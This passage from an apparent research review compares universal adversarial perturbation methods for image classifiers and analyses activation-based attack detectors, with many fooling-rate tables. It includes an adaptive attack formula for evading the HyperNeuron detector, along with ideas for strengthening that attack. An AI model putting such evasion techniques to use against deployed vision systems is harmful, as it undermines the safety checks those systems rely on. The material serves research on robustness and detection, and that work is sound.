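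On the network used for the search, Fast Feature Fool's fooling rates ranged from 43.6% on VGG-19 to 81.6% on VGG-F. The search took between 54 and 128 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 58 minutes to almost four hours for the original universal-perturbation algorithm with 10,000 images. Fast Feature Fool doesn't always find the best perturbation, because starting the search from the finished VGG-F perturbation instead of noise raised the fooling rates on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 by 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

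### GD-UAP and the range prior

GD-UAP replaces a layer's mean activation with the Euclidean norm of its activations, which gives more weight to neurons that fire strongly. If four neurons each fire at 1, their mean is 1 and their norm is 2. If one fires at 4 and the other three are silent, the mean is still 1 but the norm is 4. Mopuri and colleagues compared the two measures using training images and the same improved search. The norm raised the fooling rate from 88.4% to 91.5% on CaffeNet, from 72.7% to 77.8% on VGG-16 and from 65.4% to 66.7% on ResNet-152.

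The second change concerns the input. A perturbation that excites a network by itself may do much less when a photograph is present, because the photograph has a far larger range (0 to 255) and largely determines which ReLUs are active. GD-UAP can therefore use a "range prior". It adds the perturbation to random noise d, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean as the training images and 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. The loss is then

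Loss = −Σ log(‖l₁(d + δ)‖ × … × ‖l_K(d + δ)‖)

where lᵢ stands for the activations of layer i and the sum runs over many samples of d. A third version uses real training images in place of d, but still ignores their labels and the network's predictions.

"Data-free" is a slight exaggeration. The range prior needs the average pixel value of the training data. GD-UAP also tests its perturbations on 1,000 images from Pascal VOC, an unrelated collection, to decide when to stop and which perturbation to keep. The choice of perturbation therefore depends partly on how well it changes labels, although the gradients come only from activations.

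The table gives fooling rates on the network used for the search. For comparison, the last column repeats the results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, training images | Original algorithm, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 86.0% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
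| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | – | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

With the range prior, the mean fooling rate across the six networks is 69.24%, compared with 8% to 13% for random noise of the same maximum size. This is good evidence for the weaker claim that over-activation is one way attacks succeed. It doesn't prove that the extra firing itself changes the labels, because a perturbation that makes neurons fire also changes which neurons fire.

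GD-UAP is weakest on ResNet-152, where it reached only 37.3%, against 84.0% for the original algorithm. Even with training images, it remained 17 points behind. The network is vulnerable to universal perturbations, but searching for large activations finds only some of that vulnerability.

ResNet-152 looks even more unusual in the transfer results. In the next table, each row is the network on which Mopuri and colleagues computed the perturbation (with the range prior), and each column is the network they attacked with it.

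| Computed on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 87.0% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 38.6% |
| VGG-F | 59.9% | 91.9% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 40.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 44.7% | 46.1% | 71.4% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 34.6% |
| VGG-16 | 50.1% | 55.7% | 46.6% | 63.1% | 56.0% | 36.8% |
| VGG-19 | 49.1% | 53.5% | 40.9% | 55.7% | 64.7% | 35.8% |
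| ResNet-152 | 38.4% | 37.2% | 33.2% | 27.8% | 26.5% | 37.3% |

Perturbations computed on VGG-F and CaffeNet fooled ResNet-152 slightly more often than the one designed to make ResNet-152's own layers fire. Across all pairs of different networks, the mean fooling rate was 45.13%. On the five networks that both methods cover, this mean was 41.3% with Fast Feature Fool and 50.2% with GD-UAP.

An activation objective's main advantage is that it works when the attacker lacks suitable images. With the range prior's noise in place of photographs, the original algorithm reached only 10.6% on GoogLeNet, no better than random noise, while GD-UAP reached 71.4%. Photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes, raised the original algorithm's rate to only 28.2%. The original algorithm moves images across decision boundaries, so it needs images that start on the correct side, which noise doesn't provide.

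Since the objective contains no labels, it also works on networks that don't classify whole images. Mopuri and colleagues attacked segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and measured the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. With the range prior, the overlap fell from 46.2% to 10.4% for an AlexNet-based network and from 74.9% to 58.7% for a ResNet-101-based one. Random noise lowered it by at most 1.5 points in either case. They also attacked two versions of a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. The share of pixels that met an accuracy threshold fell from 82.9% to 46.0% in the ResNet50 version and from 80.3% to 65.8% in the VGG version. ResNets therefore don't always resist over-firing better.

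### How the disturbance builds up

To find out why GD-UAP works, Mopuri and colleagues followed its perturbations through VGG-16. At each layer, they compared an image's activations with and without the perturbation and computed the relative disturbance,

‖lᵢ(x + δ) − lᵢ(x)‖ / ‖lᵢ(x)‖

The disturbance grew steadily with depth and was larger when the search used the range prior or training images. The table shows its value at the input to the final classification layer, measured on 1,000 images, alongside the fooling rate on the full validation set.

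| Perturbation | Relative shift before the classifier | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62% |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 0.867 | 45.47% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 1.142 | 63.08% |
| GD-UAP, training images | 3.169 | 77.77% |

A shift of 1.142 means that the classifier's inputs changed by more than their original size. The fooling rate clearly rises with the shift, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The classification layer computes its scores as weighted sums of these inputs, so larger shifts should change more labels anyway. The measure also counts both rises and falls in activation, and the three designed perturbations all come from the same method. The value for random noise is suspiciously small, because a change of less than 0.1% should change the labels only of images that are almost tied between two classes, yet 8.6% of labels changed.

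Mopuri and colleagues also examined a gap in the reasoning behind their method. Without a prior, the search maximises the network's response to δ alone, but the success of the attack depends on what δ does to a photograph. The two would have the same size if the network satisfied

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f(δ)

where f is the output of the last convolutional layer. On VGG-16, the size of f(δ) correlated strongly with the size of the change f(x + δ) − f(x), but the two were not approximately equal. Mopuri and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that GD-UAP works because the network is locally linear, and attribute its success to the correlation.

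ReLUs can explain why the two quantities correlate without being equal. A perturbation may make a neuron fire when it is the only input, but not when it is added to a photograph that keeps the neuron's pre-activation far below zero. Across many neurons, a perturbation that produces stronger activations on its own will usually change a photograph's activations more.

Failing the test doesn't rule out local linearity. A network can be exactly linear near a photograph and still fail, because the ReLUs active on the photograph may differ from those active on the perturbation alone.

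If perturbations fool networks partly by growing from layer to layer, a network whose early layers cannot enlarge them should be harder to fool. Mopuri and colleagues tested this with a hybrid network that starts with a scattering transform, a fixed operation with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and continues with ordinary learned layers. Perturbations computed on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid on 25% to 39% of images, about 13 percentage points less on average than when perturbations from each of those two networks were applied to the other. They didn't compute perturbations on the hybrid itself, so an attacker who did might well fool it more often.

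### Dilate loss and TRM-UAP: measuring before the ReLU

GD-UAP measures each layer after the ReLU, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation adds nothing to the norm or the gradient. This is true even at −0.1, where a slight increase would make the neuron fire. Two later objectives avoid this problem by using pre-activations, but they treat negative values in opposite ways.

Dilate loss uses the norm of a layer's output before the nonlinearity. Let C be the layer's pre-activations, C₊ the positive ones and C₋ the negative ones (with zeros elsewhere in each case). Then

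‖C‖² = ‖C₊‖² + ‖C₋‖²

and moving a pre-activation from −1 to −5 improves the objective as much as moving one from 1 to 5. After the ReLU, however, the first neuron still outputs zero. Dilate loss therefore aims at a large disturbance, and over-activation is only one of the ways to get it.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, instead maximise the ratio of positive to negative pre-activations. The full objective, after taking logarithms, is

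Σ log‖C₊‖ over the first p layers − α · Σ log‖C₋‖ over the first q layers

where α sets the importance of the negative part. Shrinking the negative part can lift neurons that are slightly below zero to just above it, and the positive part then makes them fire more strongly. If the negative part is left out and p includes every layer, the objective is the same as GD-UAP's.

The cut-offs p and q leave out the deep layers, on the reasoning that early layers detect generic patterns shared by many networks, while deep layers are more specialised. Liu and colleagues chose different settings for each network. For ResNet-152, the positive part covers only the first 30% of the layers and the negative part the first 20%. For AlexNet, the positive part covers all the layers. In their tests, the best fooling rates came from leaving some activations out. But on VGG-19, the version with separate cut-offs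 produced more positive activation in total than the version that used every layer, so this result doesn't mean that less firing is better.

Their comparison of perturbations with and without the negative part is more informative, because the positive part and its cut-off stayed the same. Including the negative part raised fooling rates by about 8 to 18 points for perturbations computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. This supports the idea that activating silent neurons helps an attack, in addition to making active ones fire more strongly.

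TRM-UAP also uses more varied inputs than GD-UAP. The search adds the perturbation to Gaussian noise and to jigsaw images, which are artificial patchworks that roughly imitate the smooth areas and edges of photographs. These inputs become more complex as the search goes on. To make the comparison fair, Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP with a setup matching their own. The results differed so much from the published ones that they appear in a separate column. The final column shows results for a 2025 method that uses pseudo-semantic priors and follows the same general setup.

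| Network | GD-UAP, published (range prior) | GD-UAP, rerun | TRM-UAP | Pseudo-semantic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (CaffeNet in the first column) | 87.0% | 85.2% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 90.0% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| VGG-19 | 64.7% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3% | 46.0% | 67.5% | 85.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.4% | 45.9% | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 70.9% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

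In the rerun, the same objective gained 27 points on VGG-16 and lost 26 on GoogLeNet, probably because the pretrained weights and artificial inputs were different. A gap of 10 or 20 points between figures from separate papers may therefore not reflect any difference between their objectives. TRM-UAP improves the mean by 15.5 points over the rerun. The improvement looks larger in the paper because Liu and colleagues give the rerun's mean as 64.65%, although their five figures average 70.9%.

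### Finding better inputs in the perturbation itself

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, return to a simpler objective that maximises activation norms and has no negative part, but they change the input. They noticed that a universal perturbation varies from region to region. DenseNet-121 classified one whole pattern as a safe, but classified crops of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. Because these regions are closer to the variety of real photographs than random noise is, Lee and colleagues use them as training material.

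Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Add random noise to the current perturbation.
2. Crop ten random regions of the result and enlarge each to full size.
3. Rotate, rescale or shuffle the parts of each region.
4. Add the current perturbation again and measure how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities for each region.
5. Adjust the perturbation to increase the activation norms, giving more weight to the regions whose predictions changed least.

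The weighting makes the search depend on the network's predictions as well as its activations. The printed formula places the weight inside the logarithm, where a fixed weight would have no effect on the gradient because log(wa) = log w + log a. Lee and colleagues do report gains from the weighting, so either the program applies it differently or the gradient also passes through the weight.

In tests with ResNet-152, rotating, rescaling and shuffling the inputs made both GD-UAP and TRM-UAP less effective when the inputs were plain noise, but more effective when they were regions cropped from the perturbation. Each method kept its own objective, so a better objective can't explain the improvement.

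The next table shows mean fooling rates on the other four networks for each source network. SGA-UAP is a recent universal attack that uses the original training images.

| Computed on | TRM-UAP | Pseudo-semantic prior | SGA-UAP, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.3% | 66.5% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 57.4% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
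| GoogLeNet | 69.6% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Mean | 60.0% | 70.4% | 63.9% |

These figures use Lee and colleagues' reading of the TRM-UAP results, in which the rows are source networks. Liu and colleagues label the rows as targets, but the overall mean is the same either way. SGA-UAP does better on the source networks, with a mean of 95.9% against 90.0% for the pseudo-semantic method. Real data therefore helps most against the network the attacker already has.

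Lee and colleagues also ran TRM-UAP themselves on four other convolutional networks, after searching for its best settings. Their method had a higher fooling rate in all 16 combinations of source and target. With DenseNet-121 as the source, for example, its mean fooling rate over the four targets was 60.0%, compared with 42.9% for TRM-UAP.

Neither method worked well on DeiT3, a transformer-based image classifier. The pseudo-semantic perturbation computed on DeiT3 changed only 9.5% of DeiT3's own predictions, about as many as random noise changes on convolutional networks. The same perturbation changed an average of 43% of predictions across the five convolutional networks in the table. As with ResNet-152, a perturbation designed to make a network's own layers fire did not necessarily fool that network. Lee and colleagues suggest that both methods are less effective on transformers because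 they were designed for convolutional networks.

### Cosine-UAP: leaving the hidden layers out

Attacks that use training images usually target a network's outputs. The standard approach, according to *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), is to maximise the average prediction loss over the perturbed images. A good test of whether over-firing is a necessary objective is therefore to remove the training images but still target the outputs.

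Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, introduced a method of this kind called Cosine-UAP. For an input x, let k(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes. The search minimises the cosine similarity between the scores before and after the attack,

k(x) · k(x + δ) / (‖k(x)‖ ‖k(x + δ)‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the relative scores of the classes change. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change it. This objective does not require strong firing in the hidden layers or the output.

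In the headline comparison, Cosine-UAP with jigsaw images has a mean fooling rate of 84.1%, about 20 points above GD-UAP with the range prior. But the two methods differ in their inputs as well as their objectives. Zhang and colleagues also tried Cosine-UAP with Gaussian noise, which is much closer to GD-UAP's range prior:

| Network | GD-UAP, Gaussian noise | Cosine-UAP, Gaussian noise | Cosine-UAP, jigsaw images | Cosine-UAP, training images |
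|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (CaffeNet for GD-UAP) | 87.0% | 89.5% | 91.1% | 96.5% |
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 76.1% | 89.5% | 97.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.7% | 75.4% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3% | 49.9% | 65.4% | 90.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.4% | 48.7% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 67.9% | 84.1% | 94.2% |

When both attacks use Gaussian noise, the difference in means shrinks to about three points. Cosine-UAP is ahead on four networks and far behind on GoogLeNet. GD-UAP's results changed so much when Liu and colleagues reran it that this comparison can't show which objective is better. But attacks don't need to aim for over-firing, since Cosine-UAP does about as well and its objective doesn't use the hidden layers. Keeping the cosine objective but replacing the noise with jigsaw images adds 16 points, far more than changing the objective does.

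With real images, output objectives seem to work better than activation objectives. Using 64 images, Cosine-UAP reached 96.0% on VGG-16 and 91.8% on ResNet50, while GD-UAP reached 72.8% and 56.4% using 49. Some of the difference may come from the random rotations, crops and flips that Zhang and colleagues applied to their images. On ResNet-152, Cosine-UAP reached 90.2% with training images, so GD-UAP's poor result there reflects a limitation of the attack rather than great robustness in the network.

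At a larger perturbation limit, an attack needs no optimisation. Zhang and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to images with a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half times the usual limit. The average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers fell to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% for uniform noise under the same limit. The checkerboard may well make many neurons fire, but they did not choose it by measuring activations.

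Activation objectives may still have an advantage when the attacker doesn't know the target network. Liu and colleagues reran Cosine-UAP and compared it with TRM-UAP by how far the highest score of any wrong class exceeded that of the correct class. TRM-UAP had the larger margin for most combinations of source and target networks. The two methods differ in more than their objectives, so this result doesn't establish that over-firing is the cause.

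Over-activation could also be a common effect of successful attacks even when it isn't their objective. Zhang and colleagues looked for something similar in VGG-16 by averaging the activations within every channel and comparing each layer's averages for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two together. The combined response was more like the response to the image in the first few layers, but much more like the response to the perturbation in most of the others, especially the deep ones. GD-UAP's perturbations had a broadly similar effect, though it was weaker in the last few layers.

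The perturbation also dominates the predictions. One Cosine-UAP perturbation changed 97.4% of VGG-16's labels, and the network classified 90.1% of all the attacked images as brain coral. Zhang and colleagues also tried making this dominance the explicit goal by maximising the similarity between the scores for the perturbation alone and those for the perturbed image, but the fooling rate with training images fell from 97.4% to 94.6% on VGG-16 and from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152.

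Their layer comparison also uses cosine similarity, which measures the pattern of activations across channels, not their strength. A deep layer could show almost the same activation pattern as it does for the perturbation alone while firing no more strongly than it does on ordinary photographs.

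## What attacked inputs do to activation statistics

An attack that targets only the network's output is a better test of over-activation than a search that maximises activations, because the attack's objective doesn't reward strong firing in the hidden layers. Co and colleagues ran tests of this kind with HyperNeuron, a detector that flags an image when some of a network's channels fire far above their usual level. They tested only universal perturbations, and attacks on single images affect activations rather differently.

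### How HyperNeuron works

HyperNeuron monitors one layer of a trained network. For each new image, it summarises every channel by its mean or standard deviation and computes the z-scores described earlier. It then averages the highest z-scores, a fixed percentage of the total, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

Using only the highest z-scores lets the detector find a disturbance that affects just a few channels. Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels and the detector keeps the top 1%. If an attack raises ten channels from their clean average to a z-score of 5, the average z-score across all channels rises by only 0.05, but the detector's score is 5. A clean image would score about 2.7 if the z-scores followed a normal distribution. Channels that stop activating have no effect on the score, even when they are normally active.

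To choose the detector's layer and type of summary, Co and colleagues attacked each of ResNet50's 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) with perturbations that maximise that block's activations. Detection worked best with channel means from the eighth block, numbered 3.0. They therefore tuned the detector on attacks designed to over-activate a layer, but most of the test attacks had other objectives.

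They measure detection by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacked images caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three attacked images score 6, 4 and 2 and three clean ones score 3, 1 and 0, the attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

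A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one image in 1,000 has been attacked, and the detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean images, only about 2% of the images it flags will have been attacked.

### Full-image perturbations

Over-activation appears even in attacks that don't aim for it. The main attack raised ResNet50's classification loss over batches of ImageNet images, and its objective had no term for activations. At a perturbation limit of 8, its perturbation caused wrong labels on 83.5% of the validation images, and HyperNeuron detected it with an AUC of 0.95. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 and on two ResNet50s trained on artistically restyled photographs were also easy to detect.

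Co and colleagues also tested five targeted universal perturbations with a limit of 10:

| Target class | Images given the target label | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Palace | 70.60% | 0.970 |
| Brain coral | 83.35% | 0.980 |
| Spider web | 83.41% | 0.945 |
| Theatre curtain | 85.04% | 0.991 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 86.33% | 0.940 |

These are the best AUCs for each perturbation, apparently chosen from several layers and summaries, so a defender who has to choose one layer in advance may do slightly worse.

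Across all the attacks and sizes, perturbations that fooled the network on more images were usually easier to detect. Co and colleagues call this a trade-off between detectability and universality. Some of it is due to size, because a higher limit makes a perturbation more effective and also moves the activations further from the baseline. The five perturbations in the table avoid this problem because they all have the same limit. They show no clear trade-off, since the jigsaw-puzzle perturbation had the highest success rate and the lowest AUC, but five perturbations with similar success rates are too few to settle the question.

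### Patches and the choice of layer

An adversarial patch replaces part of the image with a pattern whose pixels can take any value. The best signal for detecting these attacks was the standard deviation of activations within each channel of block 4.2, the last residual block. The AUC was above 0.9 for patches covering at least 8% of the image and at least 0.8 for those covering 4%.

The next table shows how much each detector helps when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean images. An attack counts as successful if the network misclassifies the image and the detector doesn't flag it.

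| | No detector | Block 3.0, mean | Block 4.2, standard deviation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful full-image attacks | 80.27% | 14.43% | 78.89% | 13.52% |
| Successful patch attacks | 88.65% | 86.63% | 11.37% | 11.06% |
| Clean images accepted and correctly classified | 76.13% | 73.55% | 74.17% | 72.91% |

Each detector misses nearly all the attacks of the other kind. The last-block detector flagged fewer than 2% of the full-image attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 5% of clean images. By this measure, a full-image attack makes the last block look slightly more normal than a clean image does. Over-activation therefore appears at certain depths and in certain statistics, rather than throughout an attacked network.

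Co and colleagues suggest that patches exploit high-level features, which are found in the last layers and persist when the patch moves or rotates. A patch also covers only part of the image, which may be why its effect is visible in the spread of a channel's activations.

Using both detectors adds 0.86 milliseconds per image. SentiNet, an earlier patch detector, caught slightly more attacks in a similar test (98.5% versus 94.9%, at about the same false-alarm rate) but took around two seconds per batch.

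HyperNeuron did best on an ad blocker that looks for advertisements in screenshots of web pages. One attack hid advertisements, halving the number detected at a limit of 1, and another added enough false detections to double the number at a limit of 0.3. Channel means in several layers gave AUCs above 0.99 for both attacks. The first attack makes the network report fewer objects even though some of its hidden channels fire more. But both attacks repeat one small pattern across the whole page, which probably makes the shift in channel means easier to detect.

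### An attack that avoids high activations

Co and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that knows about the detector in block 3.0. It searches for the δ that maximises

Σᵢ [L(xᵢ + δ) − ReLU(M(xᵢ + δ) − μ)]

where L is the classification loss, M the channel means in that block and μ their clean averages. The second term penalises channels that rise above their averages and ignores those that fall below. With the detector in place, the new perturbations recovered on average 53% of the success rate that the ordinary attack achieves on an undefended network. Without the detector, they were much less effective than the ordinary attack.

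An attacker could probably do better than 53%. The objective penalises every channel above its average, but the detector uses only the highest z-scores and doesn't flag moderate ones. The objective also doesn't divide by each channel's standard deviation, so channels that vary widely anyway can account for most of the penalty. Using the detector's own score as the objective would waste less of the perturbation.

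The result suggests that high channel means in block 3.0 help universal attacks but aren't essential to them. Even this is less certain than it seems, because any extra constraint usually makes a perturbation less effective. A good control would penalise another property of the activations equally strongly and test whether the attack weakens as much.

### Promotion and suppression in attacks on single images

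An attack on a single image only has to reverse the ranking of two classes, which it can do without increasing the total activation. Suppose the last hidden layer has four channels, the score for "lamp" is the sum of the first two, and the score for "sofa" is the sum of the other two.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Lamp score | Sofa score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
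| Clean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Attacked | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The label changes from lamp to sofa, but the total stays at 10 and the norm falls from 5.5 to 5.1. If each channel has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, the highest z-score falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so HyperNeuron would be less likely to flag the attacked image than the clean one. But the pattern of activations almost reverses, with a correlation of −0.89 between the two rows. A detector can't calculate this correlation, because it never receives the clean version of an attacked image.

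Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied this kind of exchange in real networks. They divided attacked ImageNet images into squares of 13 × 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. Let d₀ be the resulting rise in the true label's score and dₜ the fall in the target label's score, with a small positive number in place of any negative value. The promotion-suppression ratio of the square is

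r = log₂(dₜ/d₀)

If removing the perturbation from a square raises the true label's score by 1 and lowers the target label's score by 4, then r = 2. Xu and colleagues call a square promotion-dominated if r is above 1, suppression-dominated if it is below −1, and balanced otherwise. In one attack that changed an image's predicted label from "badger" to "computer", the perturbation in most squares mainly promoted "computer". Balanced squares appear where the regions that matter for the two labels overlap.

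An efficient attack may need to do more than suppress the true label. Xu and colleagues tested an attack meant to change an image's label from "flatworm" to "knot". When they confined it to the region most important for "flatworm", the largest distortion in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. This restriction excluded the parts of the image where the attack had been promoting "knot".

The ratio measures class scores, so Xu and colleagues also looked at hidden channels in ResNet-152 that respond to recognisable objects, materials or colours. For each channel, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 5%. When an attack changed the prediction from table lamp to studio couch, these regions shrank for lamp channels in the last layers and grew for sofa channels. When another attack changed the prediction from airliner to seashore, airplane channels responded less and beach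 channels more. An early channel for the colour blue hardly changed, which makes sense because both sky and sea are blue.

These examples show that an attack can over-activate some channels while reducing activation in others. They don't show whether the increases and decreases cancel out, because the method records where a channel fires strongly, not the total activation.

### When the perturbation dominates the image

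A universal perturbation can't depend on a delicate exchange between two classes, because it has to work on photographs of all of them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to the network's output. They gave VGG-19 the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two together, and recorded the full list of class scores each time. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each of the first two lists and the third. For lists X and Y, this is

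r = cov(X, Y)/(σ_X σ_Y)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the input with the higher correlation is the dominant one.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. In 445 cases, the network gave the combination the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. The correlations in these pairs averaged 0.74 for the dominant photograph and 0.27 for the other.

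The results for perturbations were as follows:

| Added to the image | Correlation with the image's scores | Correlation with the perturbation's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1, pixels from 0 to 1) | 0.91 | Low |
| Targeted universal perturbation | Close to 0 | Higher than the image's |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | Lower than the perturbation's | Higher, but less dominant than when targeted |
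| Image-specific perturbation | Higher than the perturbation's | Low |

With a targeted universal perturbation, the image contributed so little to the scores that Zhang and colleagues describe it as noise added to the perturbation's features. With an image-specific perturbation, the image remained dominant, but the network still mislabeled it. They argue that an image-specific perturbation forms meaningful features only when combined with the image, so it has little effect alone. The main analysis uses one randomly chosen photograph, with further examples in a supplement.

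A perturbation could dominate the pattern of scores without making any of them unusually large, because the Pearson correlation, like cosine similarity, ignores their overall size. Dominance in this analysis is therefore different from the over-activation shown by HyperNeuron's high z-scores, though both results suggest that universal perturbations work largely independently of the image.

If photographs act as noise, the attacker's choice of photographs for the search shouldn't matter much. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, compared targeted perturbations computed with ImageNet photographs and with three other collections. Averaged over five networks, perturbations computed with ImageNet gave 64.3% of images the target label, against 63.3% with COCO, 62.9% with Pascal VOC and 60.6% with Places365. These similar rates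 fit the explanation, but the structure of the images still matters to the search, since Cosine-UAP did much worse with Gaussian noise than with jigsaw images.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a replication comes from Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied seven networks on five datasets, including ResNet50, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on ImageNet, and computed targeted universal perturbations with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which optimises the output. They didn't use z-scores. Instead, they turned each layer's activations a₁, a₂, … into proportions and calculated their entropy:

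pᵢ = e^(aᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(aⱼ), H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is high when many neurons have similar activations and low when a few are much more active than the rest. Four neurons that each fire at 1 have an entropy of 1.39. If one fires at 4 and the others are silent, the total activation is the same but the entropy is 0.26.

In the early layers of ResNet50, clean and attacked images had similar entropies. The entropies still overlapped in the middle layers, but in the deep layers the attacked images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. Sun and colleagues found similar results in the other networks, with an average gap of 16.7% between clean and attacked images. These results, from networks that Co and colleagues didn't test, support the idea that universal perturbations let a few features dominate. But they don't show that those features fire more strongly than they ever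 do on clean images, because entropy compares neurons with each other and not with their own baselines.

Nor does every attack have to lower entropy. In the lamp-and-sofa example, it rises from 0.95 to 1.28.

For attacks on single images, recent detectors mostly compare patterns of activation. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests one such detector, SAEgis, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. This autoencoder has 32,768 features and keeps only the 64 strongest for each part of the image. SAEgis finds the 256 features whose activity rises most on a sample of attacked images, then flags a new image if too many of them are active.

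Because only 64 features can be active at once, attack-related features tend to replace others rather than cause a general rise in firing.

A version of SAEgis that combines three layers caught 97.0% of attacked images on average, and 97.7% of its alarms were correct. On a different collection of images, these figures were 96.2% and 93.1%. A single layer could fail badly on an unfamiliar attack. In one test with 100 attacked images, a deep layer caught 35, an early layer 91 and the combination 99. Clean images of an unfamiliar kind sometimes activated many of the selected features too, causing false alarms.

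Distances from normal activations can also reveal attacks on single images. *AdvScan* (2026), which mainly studies detection from a chip's power consumption, measured how far the ten outputs of a ResNet-20 lay from their average for clean images of one class. The distance clearly separated clean images from those attacked with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a third standard attack. However, these outputs determine the label, so any image the network assigns to another class is likely to lie far from the average. The distance also grows whether outputs rise or fall, so the result is little evidence of over-activation.

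*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) also uses hidden layers. It compares an image's features, layer by layer, with the typical features of each class, and flags the image if it isn't similar enough to any of them. This might catch the attacked image in the lamp-and-sofa example if its mixture of channels were unusual for both lamps and sofas. But *AEGIS* (2026) cautions that detectors based on feature distances often become less effective on deeper networks and complex datasets. Scores based only on the network's output need less computation, but *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that they may miss attacks that produce a confident wrong answer.

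### Detection and cause

High channel means are a good sign of full-image universal perturbations, at least in ResNet50 and the ad blocker, and a wide spread in the last block is a good sign of patches. Attacks on single images are easier to recognise from which features are active than from overall activation strength. None of these signals is enough by itself to explain why the network answered wrongly.

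*Detect and Suppress* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to detect adversarial patches in a model that controls a robot. The probe flagged every patch of the type it was trained on and only 1.47% of clean frames. But it also flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, compared with 5.7% of frames with white patches and 2.2% with black ones, so it may have learned only to recognise a noisy texture. A second probe, trained on another type of patch, flagged only about 20% of the noise patches, which shows that what a probe detects depends on its training.

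HyperNeuron has a similar limitation, since it counts flagging a perturbed image as a successful detection even when the label hasn't changed. Its AUC therefore measures how well high activations predict perturbations rather than mistakes. To connect high activations to mistakes, one could compare images on which the same perturbation does and doesn't fool the model. If the two groups had equally high activations, over-activation would be a poor explanation of why the attack succeeds on only some images.

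Even a difference between the groups could have another explanation. If a perturbation makes a network classify an image as brain coral, channels in the last layers that respond to coral will activate strongly, as they would for a real photograph of it. Their high activations would then be part of the misclassification rather than an abnormal event that caused it. High activations in earlier layers are harder to explain this way, but they could still be a side effect of a change in the activation pattern that causes the error.

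Lowering large activations is a more direct test of whether they cause the vulnerability. Sun and colleagues report that targeted universal perturbations still succeed more than half the time against two defences that restrain large activations in deep layers, which suggests that the size of those activations is at most part of the cause.

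## Whether strongly firing neurons are the sensitive ones

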